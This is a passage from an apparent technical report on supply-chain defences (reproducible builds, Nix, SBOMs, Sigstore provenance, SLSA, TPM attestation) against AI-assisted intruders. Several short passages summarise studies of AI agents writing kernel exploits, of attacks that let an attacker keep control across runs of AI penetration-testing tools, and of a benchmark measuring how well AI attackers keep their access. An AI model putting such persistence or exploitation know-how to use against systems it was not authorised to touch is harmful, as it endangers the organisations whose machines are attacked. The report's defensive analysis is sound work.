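Looser equality has one security advantage, which is that it lets rebuilders use different tools. Dietrich and White's comparison can accept packages produced by different build programs or by different versions of the same program. An intruder who altered one of those programs would then be more likely to cause a mismatch. Bit-for-bit equality gives a stronger result about a single file, but a looser standard can reduce the risk from shared tools if its rules are sound.

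### Signatures on Linux kernel modules

Signing can make builds harder to reproduce. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, loads drivers and other optional code from files called modules. To stop intruders from loading their own modules, it can require a valid signature on each one. *The last step to secure reproducible distribution kernels* (Weißschuh, 2026) explains why none of the ways to manage the signing key works well. If each build generates a new key, no two builds match. If everyone uses the same published key, an intruder can use it too. If the distributor keeps one key secret, outsiders can't repeat the build.

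Linux distributions have made different compromises on signing kernel modules. Debian uses a fixed secret key, so only Debian can reproduce the signed result. NixOS turns module signatures off. Arch Linux keeps them and accepts a kernel package that nobody can reproduce.

In *module: Introduce hash-based integrity checking*, Weißschuh (2026) proposes replacing these signatures with hashes. The build hashes each module, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating until one hash is left, which forms a Merkle tree. The kernel file contains the final hash, and each module carries the few intermediate hashes that the kernel needs to recalculate it. If anyone changes a module, the calculation gives a different final hash and the kernel rejects the module. The build needs no secret key, so anyone can repeat it.

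The tree saves a good deal of space. Siewior (2025), who wrote a trial version, counted 4,256 modules in Debian's kernel, which need a tree of 13 levels. With 32-byte hashes, each module has to carry about 416 bytes, while a complete list in the kernel would take up about 136,000 bytes. The kernel developer Biggers (2026) notes that newer, post-quantum signatures take two to five kilobytes each. Biggers also argues that hashes are much simpler to check than signatures, so the code is less likely to contain vulnerabilities.

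Bottomley (2025), another kernel developer, objected that rebuilders could remove the signatures before they compare files. Bottomley argued that secure build systems already require signed output, so people need tools to handle signatures anyway. Arnout Engelen had replied to an earlier version of this argument, saying that removing signatures works for a kernel on its own but becomes awkward for a disk image that contains one. The rebuilder would have to unpack the image, find every signature and remove exactly the right bytes, and everyone would then have to trust the program that did this. Engelen's point is the stronger one for outside rebuilders, who could otherwise just compare two hashes.

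The scheme covers only modules that come from the same build as the kernel, so a driver from another company would still need a signature. Weißschuh posted the fifth version of the code in May 2026 and was still presenting it as a proposal at a conference in October.

### Protection at each place of entry

Rebuilding is a strong defence against tampered builds. An intruder who alters a file on the build machine, or steals a publishing password and uploads an altered package, must also alter the rebuilders' results or a tool they share. If package managers wait for confirmation before installing a file, an AI agent's speed gives it little advantage, because the agent must first break into several separate organisations.

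Rebuilding offers no protection against malicious source code, because every honest build contains the harmful code and the hashes match. An attacker who has stolen a developer's password can therefore avoid a mismatch by changing the published source instead of the finished package. Debian's new service Debaudit checks whether a Debian source package matches the original project's source. This can expose a change made between the two, but it can't show that the original is harmless.

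An unpatched flaw in the source will also be in a matching rebuild. And a thief who logs in to the club's server with an administrator's stolen key doesn't need to change the artifact. Rebuilding therefore doesn't block either of the two ways in that Google's analysts singled out in AI-run intrusions. It is more useful against worms that spread through package registries, but only when the worms publish packages that differ from their source.

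## What declared system configurations change for an intruder

An intruder who has logged in to a server can change it, for example by adding an account or editing a startup script. On an ordinary server, such changes are hard to spot among years of upgrades and repairs. *Functional Package Management with Guix* (2013) explains that package managers normally alter the operating system in place. A list of installed packages doesn't fully describe the result, because installing a package can change shared settings and users make their own changes. Without a full description, returning to an earlier state is practically impossible.

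Nix, which Eelco Dolstra began as a research project in 2002, builds software from declared configurations. NixOS is a Linux distribution based on Nix, and GNU Guix uses the same method with its own package definitions.

### How Nix generates a system

Nix keeps each package in a separate place under the directory /nix/store. The name of that place starts with a hash of 160 bits, written as 32 characters, followed by the package's name and version. Zwinger (2026), in *Nix*, describes how Nix arrives at it:

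1. A developer writes a definition that gives the package's source, its dependencies and the build steps.
2. Nix turns the definition into a derivation, a build recipe that includes the exact path of every dependency.
3. Nix computes a hash over everything in the recipe. This fixes the package's path before the build starts.
4. If that path already exists on the machine, Nix uses it. Otherwise Nix downloads the finished package from a cache or, failing that, builds it in a sandbox that hides the rest of the machine.

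In simplified form, for a package p with dependencies d₁ to dₙ:

path(p) = hash(source, build steps, settings, path(d₁), …, path(dₙ))

Each dependency's path contains a hash of its own inputs, so a program's hash reflects everything beneath it, down to the compiler.

*Lila* (2026) states explicitly that the hash covers the recipe and not the finished files. An altered package in the cache can therefore have the right path. NixOS has one central cache for more than 80,000 packages, and a user who relies on it still needs independent rebuilders to detect tampering. Zwinger mentions Trustix, a tool that compares the results from several caches.

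NixOS applies the same method to the whole operating system. According to *NICE* (2026), a single configuration can define the installed packages, services, user accounts and network settings, and Nix can apply it to a running machine or turn it into a disk image. The complete result, called a generation, has its own hash and path. NixOS switches generations by redirecting one link to the new path, so an interruption leaves the link pointing to either the old generation or the new one, never a mixture. The files that start the machine are not updated in this single step, and a new kernel still needs a restart. Old generations stay in the startup menu until someone deletes them, so an administrator can go back to one if an update fails.

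### One configuration and one changed library

Suppose the club runs its booking service directly on NixOS. Part of the configuration might be:

```
services.openssh.enable = true;
services.openssh.settings.PasswordAuthentication = false;
services.postgresql.enable = true;
networking.firewall.allowedTCPPorts = [ 443 ];
systemd.services.court-booking = {
  wantedBy = [ "multi-user.target" ];
  serviceConfig.ExecStart = "${court-booking}/bin/court-booking";
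};
```

The first two lines allow remote login but not with a simple password. The others run a database, open the port for web visitors and start the booking service whenever the machine starts. The lines contain no version numbers because the versions come from Nixpkgs, the package collection, and the club can tie its configuration to one revision of it.

In October 2026, *Broccoli2Shell* (2026) described a flaw in a widely used library for Brotli, a compression format. Specially made data could let an attacker run code in Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript on servers, and in much other software. Attackers were already exploiting it by 27 October, as Zorz (2026) reported in *Brotli bug reaches far beyond Node.js (CVE-2026-111497)*. If the club's copy of Node.js uses the shared Brotli library, the repair changes these paths (the hashes are invented and shortened):

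| Component | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Brotli | 4k1c…-brotli-1.2.0 | 9xq7…-brotli-1.2.1 |
| Node.js | m2vd…-nodejs-24 | 7hpl…-nodejs-24 |
| Booking service | c8rf…-court-booking-3 | 0jnw…-court-booking-3 |
| Whole system | s5ba…-nixos-system | gz3y…-nixos-system |
| A text editor that doesn't use Brotli | kd6w…-editor-8 | kd6w…-editor-8 |

Node.js and the booking service both get new paths because one of their inputs changed, even though their own source did not. An administrator with 300 servers can compare the last hash on each to see which have the new system. *Broccoli2Shell* warns that installing the new files is not enough. Programs that were already running go on using the faulty code until somebody restarts them, and containers need a rebuilt image.

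### Ordinary configuration tools and read-only images

Many organisations already describe their servers in text files, using tools such as Ansible. These tools change an existing machine to match the description, but the description doesn't cover the whole machine. In Zwinger's example, administrators delete a package from an Ansible configuration, but the package stays on every server until they write an explicit instruction to remove it. An intruder's extra startup script also stays, because no instruction removes it.

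In an image-based system, the publisher builds the operating system's files into one image, and an update replaces that image instead of editing files inside it. *Docker under Siege* (2025) uses the term immutable infrastructure for components that administrators replace and never alter after deployment. A container image applies the same idea on a smaller scale. Its contents are fixed, but its build instructions may not specify exact package versions, so rebuilding it next month could bring in newer packages.

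| | Ansible and similar tools | NixOS and Guix | Read-only images |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the definition covers | Selected packages and settings | Nearly all software and system settings | All files in the image |
| Package deleted from the definition | Stays installed | Absent from the next generation | Absent from the next image |
| Return to an earlier version | Usually needs manual repair | Switch to an old generation | Start an old image |
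| Databases and users' files | Outside the definition | Outside the definition | Outside the image |

Rolling back to an earlier system version brings back every flaw that administrators have fixed since, and a database that a newer program has converted may no longer work with the older version of that program.

### Shorter exposure, if the build is quick

The company in the earlier exposure-time example needed 72 hours to find its affected servers, six to build the fix and 48 to deploy it. Nix records every package that each system needs, so suppose the search now takes one hour. Suppose also that switching all the servers to the new generation takes two:

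1 + 6 + 2 = 9 hours

If attackers need ten hours to produce an exploit, the company finishes an hour ahead of them, and its exposure falls from 116 hours to zero. If they need 30 minutes, the company is exposed for 8.5 hours. That is about 93 per cent less than the 125.5 hours under the old process, but still long enough for an agent that can break in and steal data within minutes.

These savings are assumed, not measured. The one-hour search is reliable only if the records are complete, and a program that includes its own copy of Brotli's code may not list Brotli as a dependency. *Vibenix* (Monis, Schwaighofer and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for faster updates, citing earlier work that found isolated builds make it simpler to deploy critical fixes quickly. But the build now takes six of the nine hours, and Nix can make it slower.

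### Mass rebuilds

Changing a library's path also changes the path of everything that depends on it. A fix to a core library therefore forces Nix to rebuild thousands of packages whose own code has not changed.

NixOS's developers faced this problem in March 2024, after a backdoor was discovered in xz, a compression program. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) reports that NixOS had distributed the malicious version to users, although the backdoor was not active on NixOS. Nix needs xz to unpack source archives, so xz is part of the standard environment in which Nix builds almost every other package. In the forum discussion *CVE-2024-3094*, one user counted nearly 14,000 packages to rebuild for a single computer.

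The developers sent the replacement through a staging area so that it wouldn't block all other work. The first build there failed because GitHub had taken down the xz project's page. *xz backdoor* (2024) reports that after almost five days, the replacement had still not reached nixos-unstable, the main channel for recent packages. It had reached a smaller channel, which runs fewer tests but leaves users to build more software themselves. Forum participants were discussing a wait of about ten days. The developers might have moved faster if the backdoor had worked on NixOS, so this case is only a rough guide to how quickly they can respond in an emergency.

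A delay of that size would ruin the company's improved result. If its fix needed a five-day rebuild, the exposure to a ten-hour exploit would be

1 + 120 + 2 − 10 = 113 hours

which is almost the 116 hours that it had before adopting Nix. A large organisation could build with its own machines instead of waiting for the public cache, at a price.

xz is an extreme case but not a unique one. A participant in the same discussion made trial changes to other libraries and counted the rebuilds for one type of processor. A change to libunwind affected 7,790 packages, elfutils 36,058, libxml2 50,197 and Python 66,773.

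Guix has a shortcut called grafting, which replaces a faulty library without rebuilding the packages that use it. Guix builds the repaired library, then searches existing packages for the old library's path and writes the new one over it. Zwinger explains that this works only if the two paths have the same length and every reference is in plain form. If a program stores the path in compressed data, the search misses it, and the program may keep using the faulty library. NixOS has a similar function, but administrators have to request each replacement.

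More recent figures come from Determinate Systems, which sells security fixes for Nix packages. Its *Determinate Secure Packages CVE Remediation Dashboard* (2026) listed 3,057 vulnerabilities fixed in the 30 days to 18 November. The company fixed only 70 of them (2 per cent) on the day it started work, 21 per cent by the next day and 63 per cent within three days. Few fixes could therefore have been ready before a ten-hour exploit. These times also exclude any delay between a flaw becoming public and work starting, and the time customers take to deploy the fix. However, many of these flaws are probably of little interest to attackers, and the company gives the less severe ones longer deadlines.

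A read-only image takes minutes to install, but repairs delivered this way can be even slower to arrive if the publisher takes months to release the image. Google's Pixel phones receive their operating system as read-only images. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) gave AI agents public repairs to the Linux kernel and had them look for ways to attack Android phones that didn't yet have those repairs. The agents produced working exploits for 17 flaws, with a median of 14.3 hours of agent work. Repairs took a median of 181 days to reach Pixel phones, though that figure rests on only eight combinations of flaw and phone. The exploits also required the attacker to have an app on the phone already.

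### Finding changes that nobody declared

Administrators can compare a machine with its full definition. On NixOS, they can calculate the path of the system their configuration should produce, then check whether the server's system link points there. If it doesn't, the server has missed an update or somebody has installed a different system.

A correct link is weaker evidence, because an intruder with root access (full control of the machine) can alter a program without changing its path, even though store files are normally read-only. The intruder can also make the server give false answers. NixOS also doesn't define everything on the server. By default, it keeps accounts that someone has added by hand, so an intruder's account can survive every later update.

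Some read-only systems use dm-verity, a Linux feature that compares each block of a disk with a trusted hash whenever the machine reads it, and refuses a block that has changed. This can prevent an altered program from running, while the NixOS comparison only detects a change afterwards. A reader's comment on LWN's *A backdoor in xz* (2024) describes such a setup at home. The reader accepts that an intruder could take over the running system for a while, but expects a restart to restore the clean one. Any secrets the machine decrypted in the meantime would still be exposed.

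### What survives when a machine is replaced

Replacing a suspect machine with one generated from a clean definition removes altered programs, hidden accounts, startup scripts and anything the intruder left running, without anyone having to find them first. Replacement is more thorough than switching generations on the same machine, which leaves users' files and much of the stored data in place.

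*pokiSEC* (2025), which describes a disposable container for studying malware, expresses the remaining risk as a product:

P(persistence) = P(malware writes outside the container) × P(someone attaches that storage again)

The second probability has to be the chance of reattachment given that the malware has escaped. If the first probability is 0.2 and the second is 0.1, their product is 0.02. In malware research, the second probability can be close to zero because researchers can throw everything away. The tennis club must attach its membership database to the new server, so the second probability is 1 for that database. The remaining risk from the database is then the full chance that the intruder has hidden something in it, such as an extra administrator in the members table.

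*Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) found such gaps in ten of the 12 AI penetration-testing systems it attacked, all of which run their tools in disposable containers. In those ten, an attacker could keep control from one operation to the next. One system, RedAmon, gave its container write access to a host folder that held the code of its tool server. An intruder inside the container could change that code, and the change remained on the host afterwards. Read-only access to the folder would have prevented this.

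Restarting a container, unlike recreating it, keeps the changes made inside it. *CyberPersistBench* (2026), a test of how well AI attackers keep their access, treats these as separate events. After the AI installs its foothold, the evaluator revokes the original credentials, stops processes and restarts services. Depending on the task, the evaluator then reboots the machine, restarts the container or recreates it. A defender could use the same sequence to check what a planned "clean" replacement removes.

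Regular replacement does little against a fast thief. Suppose the club replaces its server every 24 hours, and an agent that breaks in at a random time needs 20 minutes to copy the database. The chance that a replacement interrupts the theft is

20 / (24 × 60) ≈ 0.014

or about 1.4 per cent. Hourly replacement raises it to 33 per cent, but an interrupted agent can return through the same flaw unless the new system includes a repair. Stolen passwords will work on the new server too, until someone changes them. Replacement is much more useful against spies who want to stay for months, since each new machine forces them to break in again or find a hiding place in the data.

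### The configuration as a target

A declared system's configuration repository controls every server. If an intruder steals credentials that allow changes to the repository and adds an account, and the company deploys changes automatically, its new two-hour deployment will install that account on every server. Rollback can remove the account, but only after somebody notices it. Requiring a second person to approve each change therefore matters more than it did when administrators edited machines one at a time.

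Passwords and keys also have to be kept outside the configuration, with their own protection, because Nix makes the files in its store readable by every user of the machine. If the club writes its database password into the configuration, the password can end up in the store, where an intruder with even a minor account can read it. Keeping these secrets separate means the declared configuration is never quite a full description of a working server.

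Identical servers also share their flaws, so an exploit that works on one of the company's machines will probably work on the others without an agent having to adjust for odd versions or leftover settings. Uniformity also lets the company test one fix and apply it everywhere, so the net effect depends on whether the company patches a flaw before an intruder exploits it.

Nix itself has had serious flaws, several of them in the daemon, a background program that carries out builds and usually runs as root. *CVE-2026-39860* (2026), published on 8 April in the public vulnerability database OSV, rates the severity of one of these flaws at 9.0 out of 10. The *Nix security advisory* explains that anyone allowed to submit a build, which by default means every user, could overwrite files as root. All default NixOS installations were vulnerable. The developers had introduced the flaw while fixing an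 earlier security flaw. Before the announcement, the NixOS team temporarily moved its central build machines to Lix, a variant of Nix without the flaw. Ordinary users had to wait, and one pointed out after the announcement that two of the main channels still offered the vulnerable version.

A month later, Lix was vulnerable too. On 4 May, Gerbet (2026) announced in *Local privilege escalation in Lix and Nix* that memory errors in both programs again gave local attackers root access. Guix was not affected that time, but an earlier *Security Advisory*, from 2025, covered all three. In October, Christensen (2026) announced in *Changelog* fixes for four more vulnerabilities in Determinate Nix, a commercial version of Nix. One of them gave local users higher privileges through the daemon. Eight days later, Christensen (2026) announced in another *Changelog* that Determinate Nix also needed a fix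 for the Brotli flaw.

An intruder needs some access to the machine to exploit the daemon flaws. Someone who has taken over a weak web service can use them to try to gain control of the whole server, but they don't let a stranger in from the internet. Administrators can reduce the danger by allowing only trusted accounts to submit builds, or by building systems elsewhere and sending them to the servers.

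### Evidence from real intrusions

No controlled or field study appears to show that organisations with declared or immutable systems suffer fewer or shorter intrusions. *Docker under Siege* asserts that immutable infrastructure reduces vulnerabilities, but it argues from how the design works, not from a comparison of intrusion rates. Zwinger's review of research on Nix covers reproducibility, trust in packages and the resources rebuilding requires. The argument for faster recovery is still good, because the mechanism is simple and anyone can test it by replacing a server and timing the work. The effect on intrusions is harder to establish because organisations that can run NixOS probably have unusually skilled administrators, so a lower rate of break-ins among them might have little to do with the software.

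## What software inventories and build records tell a defender

Most organisations have no complete definition of their servers, so when a flaw becomes public, they first have to work out which of their programs contain the faulty component, and then which machines run those programs. A software bill of materials (SBOM) helps them find the programs.

### Looking up a flaw

Suppose the tennis club also runs a membership program written in Java. The program uses Log4j, a free library that records what a program is doing. Part of the SBOM, in the common format CycloneDX, might be:

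```
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.6",
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "library",
      "name": "log4j-core",
      "version": "2.14.1",
      "purl": "pkg:maven/org.apache.logging.log4j/log4j-core@2.14.1"
    }
  ]
}
```

The "purl" line is a package URL, which combines the package system (Maven, for Java), the publisher, the name and the version. A full SBOM has an entry like this for every component and usually records which component depends on which. SPDX, the other common format, holds much the same information.

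When somebody reports a flaw, public databases list the affected package and versions. A scanner compares that entry with every SBOM the organisation holds and returns the programs that match. The organisation still needs a list of the machines where each program is installed, because an SBOM doesn't contain one.

Suppose that the company in the exposure-time example has both lists and they are accurate. If its search takes one hour instead of 72, and the other steps take as long as before, its exposure to a ten-hour exploit is

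1 + 6 + 48 − 10 = 45 hours

compared with 116 hours originally. Deployment now accounts for most of the delay, and an SBOM does nothing to speed that up.

A match doesn't always mean that the program is in danger. As *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) points out, a program may include a vulnerable component without ever running the faulty code. A vendor can explain this in a VEX statement (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange):

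```
product:        membership 2.3
component:      log4j-core 2.14.1
vulnerability:  CVE-2021-44228
status:         not affected
justification:  vulnerable code not in execute path
```

The other possible statuses are "affected", "fixed" and "under investigation". Scanners can read these statements and drop warnings that don't apply, but not reliably. In *Hidden Dependencies and Component Variants in SBOM-Based Software Composition Analysis*, Rasheed, McPhee and colleagues (2026) wrote four small Java applications, each using a library that depended on an old, vulnerable version of Log4j. A VEX statement declared that the library never reached the flaw. Three of the applications also used Log4j directly, so a correct scanner would have dropped the warning only for the fourth.

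None of the three scanners tested kept the warnings about the three real problems and dropped the one false warning. Grype and CVE-Bin-Tool kept all four, so a defender would waste some time on the false one. Trivy dropped all four, which is more dangerous because it hid the three real problems.

VEX is also slow to produce. William Enck's 2026 keynote *Securing the Software Supply Chain* notes that people often have to work out the status by hand. If attackers have an exploit within ten hours, many vendors will probably still be reporting "under investigation".

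### Log4Shell and the search for affected machines

The flaw in the example, CVE-2021-44228, is better known as Log4Shell. An attacker who got a chosen piece of text into a program's log, perhaps by typing it as a user name, could make the server download and run code. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a public-private panel that reviewed the US response, described thousands of security professionals searching hundreds of millions of potentially affected devices.

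Attackers moved quickly even without AI agents. The flaw became public on 9 December 2021, and one company saw a jump in scanning for it within two hours. Five days after disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was counting 400 attempted attacks per second. Log4j's developers had put the fix in their public source code on 5 December, five days before the official release, and the post that made the flaw public examined a pre-release version. The board thought it reasonable to suspect that somebody had found the flaw through the public fix, but couldn't confirm it.

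Defenders also had to search more than once. Between 14 and 28 December, Log4j's developers released three more versions to fix further flaws. An organisation with a good inventory could have repeated its search with little effort each time, while one that had searched by hand might have had to start again. According to HSToday, one US federal department spent 33,000 hours defending itself against the Log4j flaws.

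The Cyber Safety Review Board spoke with groups representing organisations that already used software bills of materials (SBOMs), and none reported having used them to find vulnerable copies of Log4j, according to the board's report as quoted in *Cyber Safety Review Board report proposes additional work to make 'SBOM' functional* (Friedman, 2022). FedScoop reported this as a finding about all of the nearly 80 organisations the board canvassed, and added that some of them had no SBOMs. Yet people often cite Log4Shell as proof that SBOMs speed up patching. *Policy-driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub* (2025), for example, states that organisations with an SBOM could quickly check whether they had the vulnerable version.

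The board found that the most effective responders "understood their use of Log4j" and had technical resources and mature processes for managing their systems. An SBOM could contribute to that understanding, but so could any accurate inventory. As with NixOS, better-run organisations are probably more likely to adopt SBOMs, so simply comparing patching times between organisations with and without them would exaggerate the effect of SBOMs.

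Even a simple comparison of patching speed with and without SBOMs seems to be missing. *Advanced Vulnerability Scanning for Open Source Software* (2026) calculated that open-source projects took an average of 5.83 days to release versions with a repaired Log4j, but did not separate projects by whether they used SBOMs. The claim that SBOMs lead to faster patching is plausible but unproven. Tools have improved since 2021, but *Software Dark Matter* (Reddypalle, Roellke and Torres-Arias, 2026) says that when organisations responded to a serious flaw in the web framework React in December 2025, they still had no established automatic way to be sure whether a program contained the faulty component.

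### Components that are missing from the list

Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested three widely used SBOM generators on popular GitHub projects, 2,050 in JavaScript and 1,276 in Rust. They made a fresh lockfile for each project and measured how many of its packages each tool reported.

| Tool | JavaScript packages reported | Rust packages reported | Result when the lockfile was missing |
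|---|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 99% | 99% | Nearly complete for JavaScript, 3% for Rust |
| Syft | 44% | 100% | Empty list |
| Trivy | 33% | 84% | Empty list |

The JavaScript figures are low largely because tools differ in which packages they include in an SBOM. Many JavaScript packages are development dependencies, such as testing tools, which developers use but don't ship. Trivy is meant to leave these out. Syft leaves them out for npm projects but includes them for projects that use other package managers. In one npm project, Syft listed all 2,249 packages meant for the finished program and none of the 4,930 development packages.

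A software bill of materials (SBOM) that listed only deployed software would be good enough for finding a flaw on a running server. It would not help find the laptops and build machines that had run a malicious testing tool, and those machines often hold the passwords an intruder needs to publish more malware. Prado and colleagues therefore argue that organisations need one SBOM for development and another for deployment.

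An empty list is worse than an incomplete one, because a lookup in it finds no matches and the program appears safe. Tools can also report different names for the same package. One project in the study installed @hot-loader/react-dom under the alias react-dom. Syft reported the real name and the other tools reported the alias, so the same lookup could succeed with one tool's SBOM and fail with another's. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) found that GitHub's tool gh-sbom reported package versions with only 66.6 per cent accuracy in a test on Python projects.

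Comparing an inventory with a lockfile can't reveal code that no package manager installed. In *Poking Around in the Dark*, Reichmann, Krane and colleagues (2026) ran five SBOM tools on test programs they had built in Python, Java, Go, PHP, Rust and C, which brought in outside code in different ways. The tools were good at finding packages that a package manager had installed, but they missed nearly all the code that entered during the build or while the program was running. In static linking, for example, a C compiler copies a library into the finished program, so the library no longer exists as a separate file.

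Reichmann and colleagues blame some of these gaps on the lack of an agreed definition of "component". By their reading, code that a program loads while running is a component under the German cybersecurity agency's definition but not under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which will make SBOMs compulsory for many products.

Copied code is especially hard to find. Rasheed and colleagues gave four scanners the SBOM of an application that contained a renamed copy of a vulnerable Log4j library. None found the flaw when the SBOM was in CycloneDX format, even when it named the original library. Three found it when the SBOM was in SPDX format, but only if it explicitly linked the copy to the original. Rasheed and colleagues expect AI programming tools to make this problem more common, because the tools tend to write code directly into a program where a developer would have used a package.

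Container images have similar gaps. Reddypalle and colleagues examined Debian- and Ubuntu-based images among the 5,000 most downloaded on Docker Hub, a public registry. Every image contained files that did not belong to any package the usual tools would recognise, and in the median image these made up 21 per cent of files. Most were harmless, and keeping only files that could affect how the software ran or that contained secrets left about 1 per cent of files to check.

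In one serious case, an image for the build system Jenkins contained a private key that identified the machine to anyone logging in. Every container started from the image had the same key, so an attacker could impersonate a build machine. In another part of the study, 57 Jenkins plugins contained a different version of a library from the one they declared. An SBOM based on the declaration could list a safe version while the plugin contained a vulnerable one.

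Scanners also disagree about which components are vulnerable. Reddypalle and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which nine tools found between 17 and 332 vulnerable dependencies in the same application. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a review of published research, describes large differences between the results of Trivy and Grype on the same artifacts. A match in an SBOM is therefore a good reason to investigate a program, but the absence of a match is weak evidence that the program is safe. For a flaw as serious as Log4Shell, defenders should also search the files on their machines.

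### Provenance and short-lived keys

An accurate SBOM still doesn't show who built an artifact. That is the purpose of provenance, which usually takes the form of an in-toto statement. in-toto is an open format for signed claims about software. Each statement has a subject, which identifies an artifact by its hash, and a predicate, which contains the claim. A simplified statement for the booking service might be:

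```
subject
  name:      court-booking version 3
  sha256:    5f2c…
predicate
  source:    club/court-booking, revision 9ab1…
  workflow:  release.yml
  builder:   GitHub-hosted machine
```

An intruder can't reuse the statement for an altered image, because the altered image would have a different hash. But the intruder could write a new statement, so somebody has to sign the genuine one. Developers used to sign statements with private keys that they kept for years, and anyone who stole such a key could sign until the owner noticed.

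Sigstore, a free signing service, replaces the long-lived key with one that exists for a single release:

1. The build pipeline asks its host, such as GitHub, for an identity token. This is a short signed message that names the repository and the workflow, the file of build instructions that the host is running.
2. The signing tool creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key to Sigstore with the token.
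3. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to that workflow. The certificate expires after about ten minutes.
4. The tool signs the provenance and discards the private key.
5. Sigstore adds the signature to a public log. Users can check that the signature dates from those ten minutes, and the project's owners can watch the log for signatures they didn't expect.

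Trusted publishing uses the same kind of token to log in to a registry. npm, PyPI and several other registries accept it from an approved pipeline, so developers no longer have to store a publishing password that an intruder could steal. But an intruder who gets code into the pipeline can use the token during the build. Enck quotes the developer Andrew Nesbitt's warning that registries that rely on trusted publishing now depend on the security of GitHub's build service, which lacks some of the protections the registries require.

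### Whom the user has to trust

SLSA grades build pipelines by how hard it is to forge their provenance. At higher build levels, users have to trust fewer people.

| Build level | What it requires | Whom the user must trust | How an intruder can forge the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the artifact was built, which may be unsigned | Everyone who can change the artifact or its record before installation | By editing it |
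| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | The service, and every developer who can influence the build | By attacking the build, which may be easy |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing keys out of their reach | The people who run the service | By exploiting a flaw in the service |

SLSA level 1 mostly catches mistakes, such as a release built from the wrong version of the source. Level 2 protects against changes made after the build, and level 3 against interference during it. The SLSA specification describes an attack on a level 3 service as beyond most adversaries, but that judgement is less reassuring now that AI models have become much better at exploiting flaws.

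On GitHub, developers currently reach level 3 by using a shared workflow that they can't edit, so users then depend on whoever controls that workflow, according to SLSA. The level also applies only to the artifact itself, so the club's booking service could reach level 3 while containing a calendar package with no provenance.

None of the build levels covers harmful source code. Version 1.2 of the specification added a separate source track, which SLSA's *Source* divides into four levels. At level 1 the project only uses version control, and users have to trust everyone who can change the source. Level 2 requires the hosting service to preserve the history and sign a record of who made each change. A malicious developer can still add a backdoor at this level, but will leave evidence. At level 3 the service also enforces the project's own rules, such as requiring every change to pass certain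 tests, so users have to trust that the rules are sensible.

Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to each change. One stolen account is then not enough to alter the source, although a reviewer may overlook a well-disguised backdoor and an intruder might control two accounts. Projects can also exempt automated tools from the second review, so users have to trust those tools.

### Checking more than the signature

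A valid signature shows only that somebody with an accepted identity signed the statement. An intruder can create a repository, build a malicious package there and obtain valid provenance for it. To detect this, the user's package manager needs a record of which repository and build service the package should come from. It can then apply further rules, such as accepting only reviewed changes on the main branch.

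The table compares three policies. In each case the intruder is trying to publish a malicious version of court-booking.

| What the intruder does | Any valid signature | Expected source and builder | Expected source and builder, main branch and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steals a registry password and uploads a package built in the intruder's own repository | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| Uses a developer's account to release an unreviewed branch | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
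| Gets malicious code into the normal release build | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

The last row describes the May 2026 attack on the JavaScript project TanStack, in which malicious packages carried valid provenance that named the correct repository and workflow. According to SLSA, a build service that met level 3 would have blocked the attackers' route. npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2, so a user who required level 3 would have to reject most npm packages.

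An independent rebuild could also have exposed the change, because the rebuilder's machines would not have run the malicious code. Provenance identifies the source and build instructions that a rebuilder needs, and the rebuild tests whether they produce the published file.

Somebody also has to decide which source to expect. If the club has installed earlier versions from club/court-booking, its package manager can require the same repository next time. For a package the club has never used, a developer has to find the right repository and could be misled by an impostor. Large organisations can hand this work to a verifier that checks all the records and signs a single summary. This saves effort, but users then have to trust the verifier as well.

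A registry can apply these checks when a developer uploads a package, and a package manager can apply them when a user downloads it. Even if nobody enforces the checks, provenance records help investigators. If an intruder takes over a build service for a day, the records show which artifacts the service built that day and need replacing.

### If a signature scheme fails

All these policies assume that nobody can forge a signature. In their statement of 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses they had found lay in the underlying mathematics and they saw no immediate threat to the public. Both companies plan to move their systems to the post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027.

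The companies didn't name an algorithm or specify whether the weaknesses affect signatures, so nobody can tell from the statement whether Sigstore or any other signing system is secure. The statement does imply that organisations should know which signature schemes they rely on and be able to replace them without rebuilding the systems that use them.

A replacement labelled "post-quantum" is not necessarily safe. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. An AI model helped find the attack, which affected no system in everyday use.

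If an intruder broke a signature scheme that a signing service used, they could forge a certificate for any repository, and the false provenance would satisfy even a strict policy. Hash comparisons would still work as long as the hash function was sound, so a lockfile would detect a swapped package and a rebuilder could find that an artifact didn't match its source. The rebuilder would, however, need another secure way to send the result to users.

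### Could an inventory help an attacker?

A user's software can use provenance to reject a tampered artifact before installation. A software bill of materials (SBOM) doesn't block attacks by itself, but it can help a defender find machines with an unpatched flaw faster. The defender still has to repair those machines. An SBOM helps against malicious source code only after somebody has identified the harmful package, and it does little against stolen credentials.

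The same list could also help an intruder choose targets. If the club and other organisations published their SBOMs, an AI agent could read them when a new flaw appeared and skip every organisation that didn't use the affected component. This might matter more than it used to, since CrowdStrike found that the size of AI-run campaigns depends mainly on how much computing the attacker can pay for.

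Attackers have little need for a software bill of materials (SBOM) when anyone can download the software. They can examine it themselves, or simply try an exploit on every server they can reach, as they did with Log4Shell. Defenders need the list more, because they have to find every vulnerable machine, while an attacker needs only one. An SBOM for a private program is likely to be more useful to attackers, and a list of which servers run it more useful still. A company can get most of the benefit by sharing SBOMs with its customers but not its list of machines.

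## What remote attestation proves, and what laboratory attacks have shown

Rebuilds and build records can show that the file in a registry is genuine, but not that a particular server is running it. An intruder who controls the server can make it send false reports of what it is running. Remote attestation gets this report from hardware that the server's software can't easily alter.

### Measured boot

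Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip with its own keys and registers. Software can't write a value of its choice into the registers that record a startup. It can only give the chip a new measurement, and the chip then updates the register:

new = H(old || H(component))

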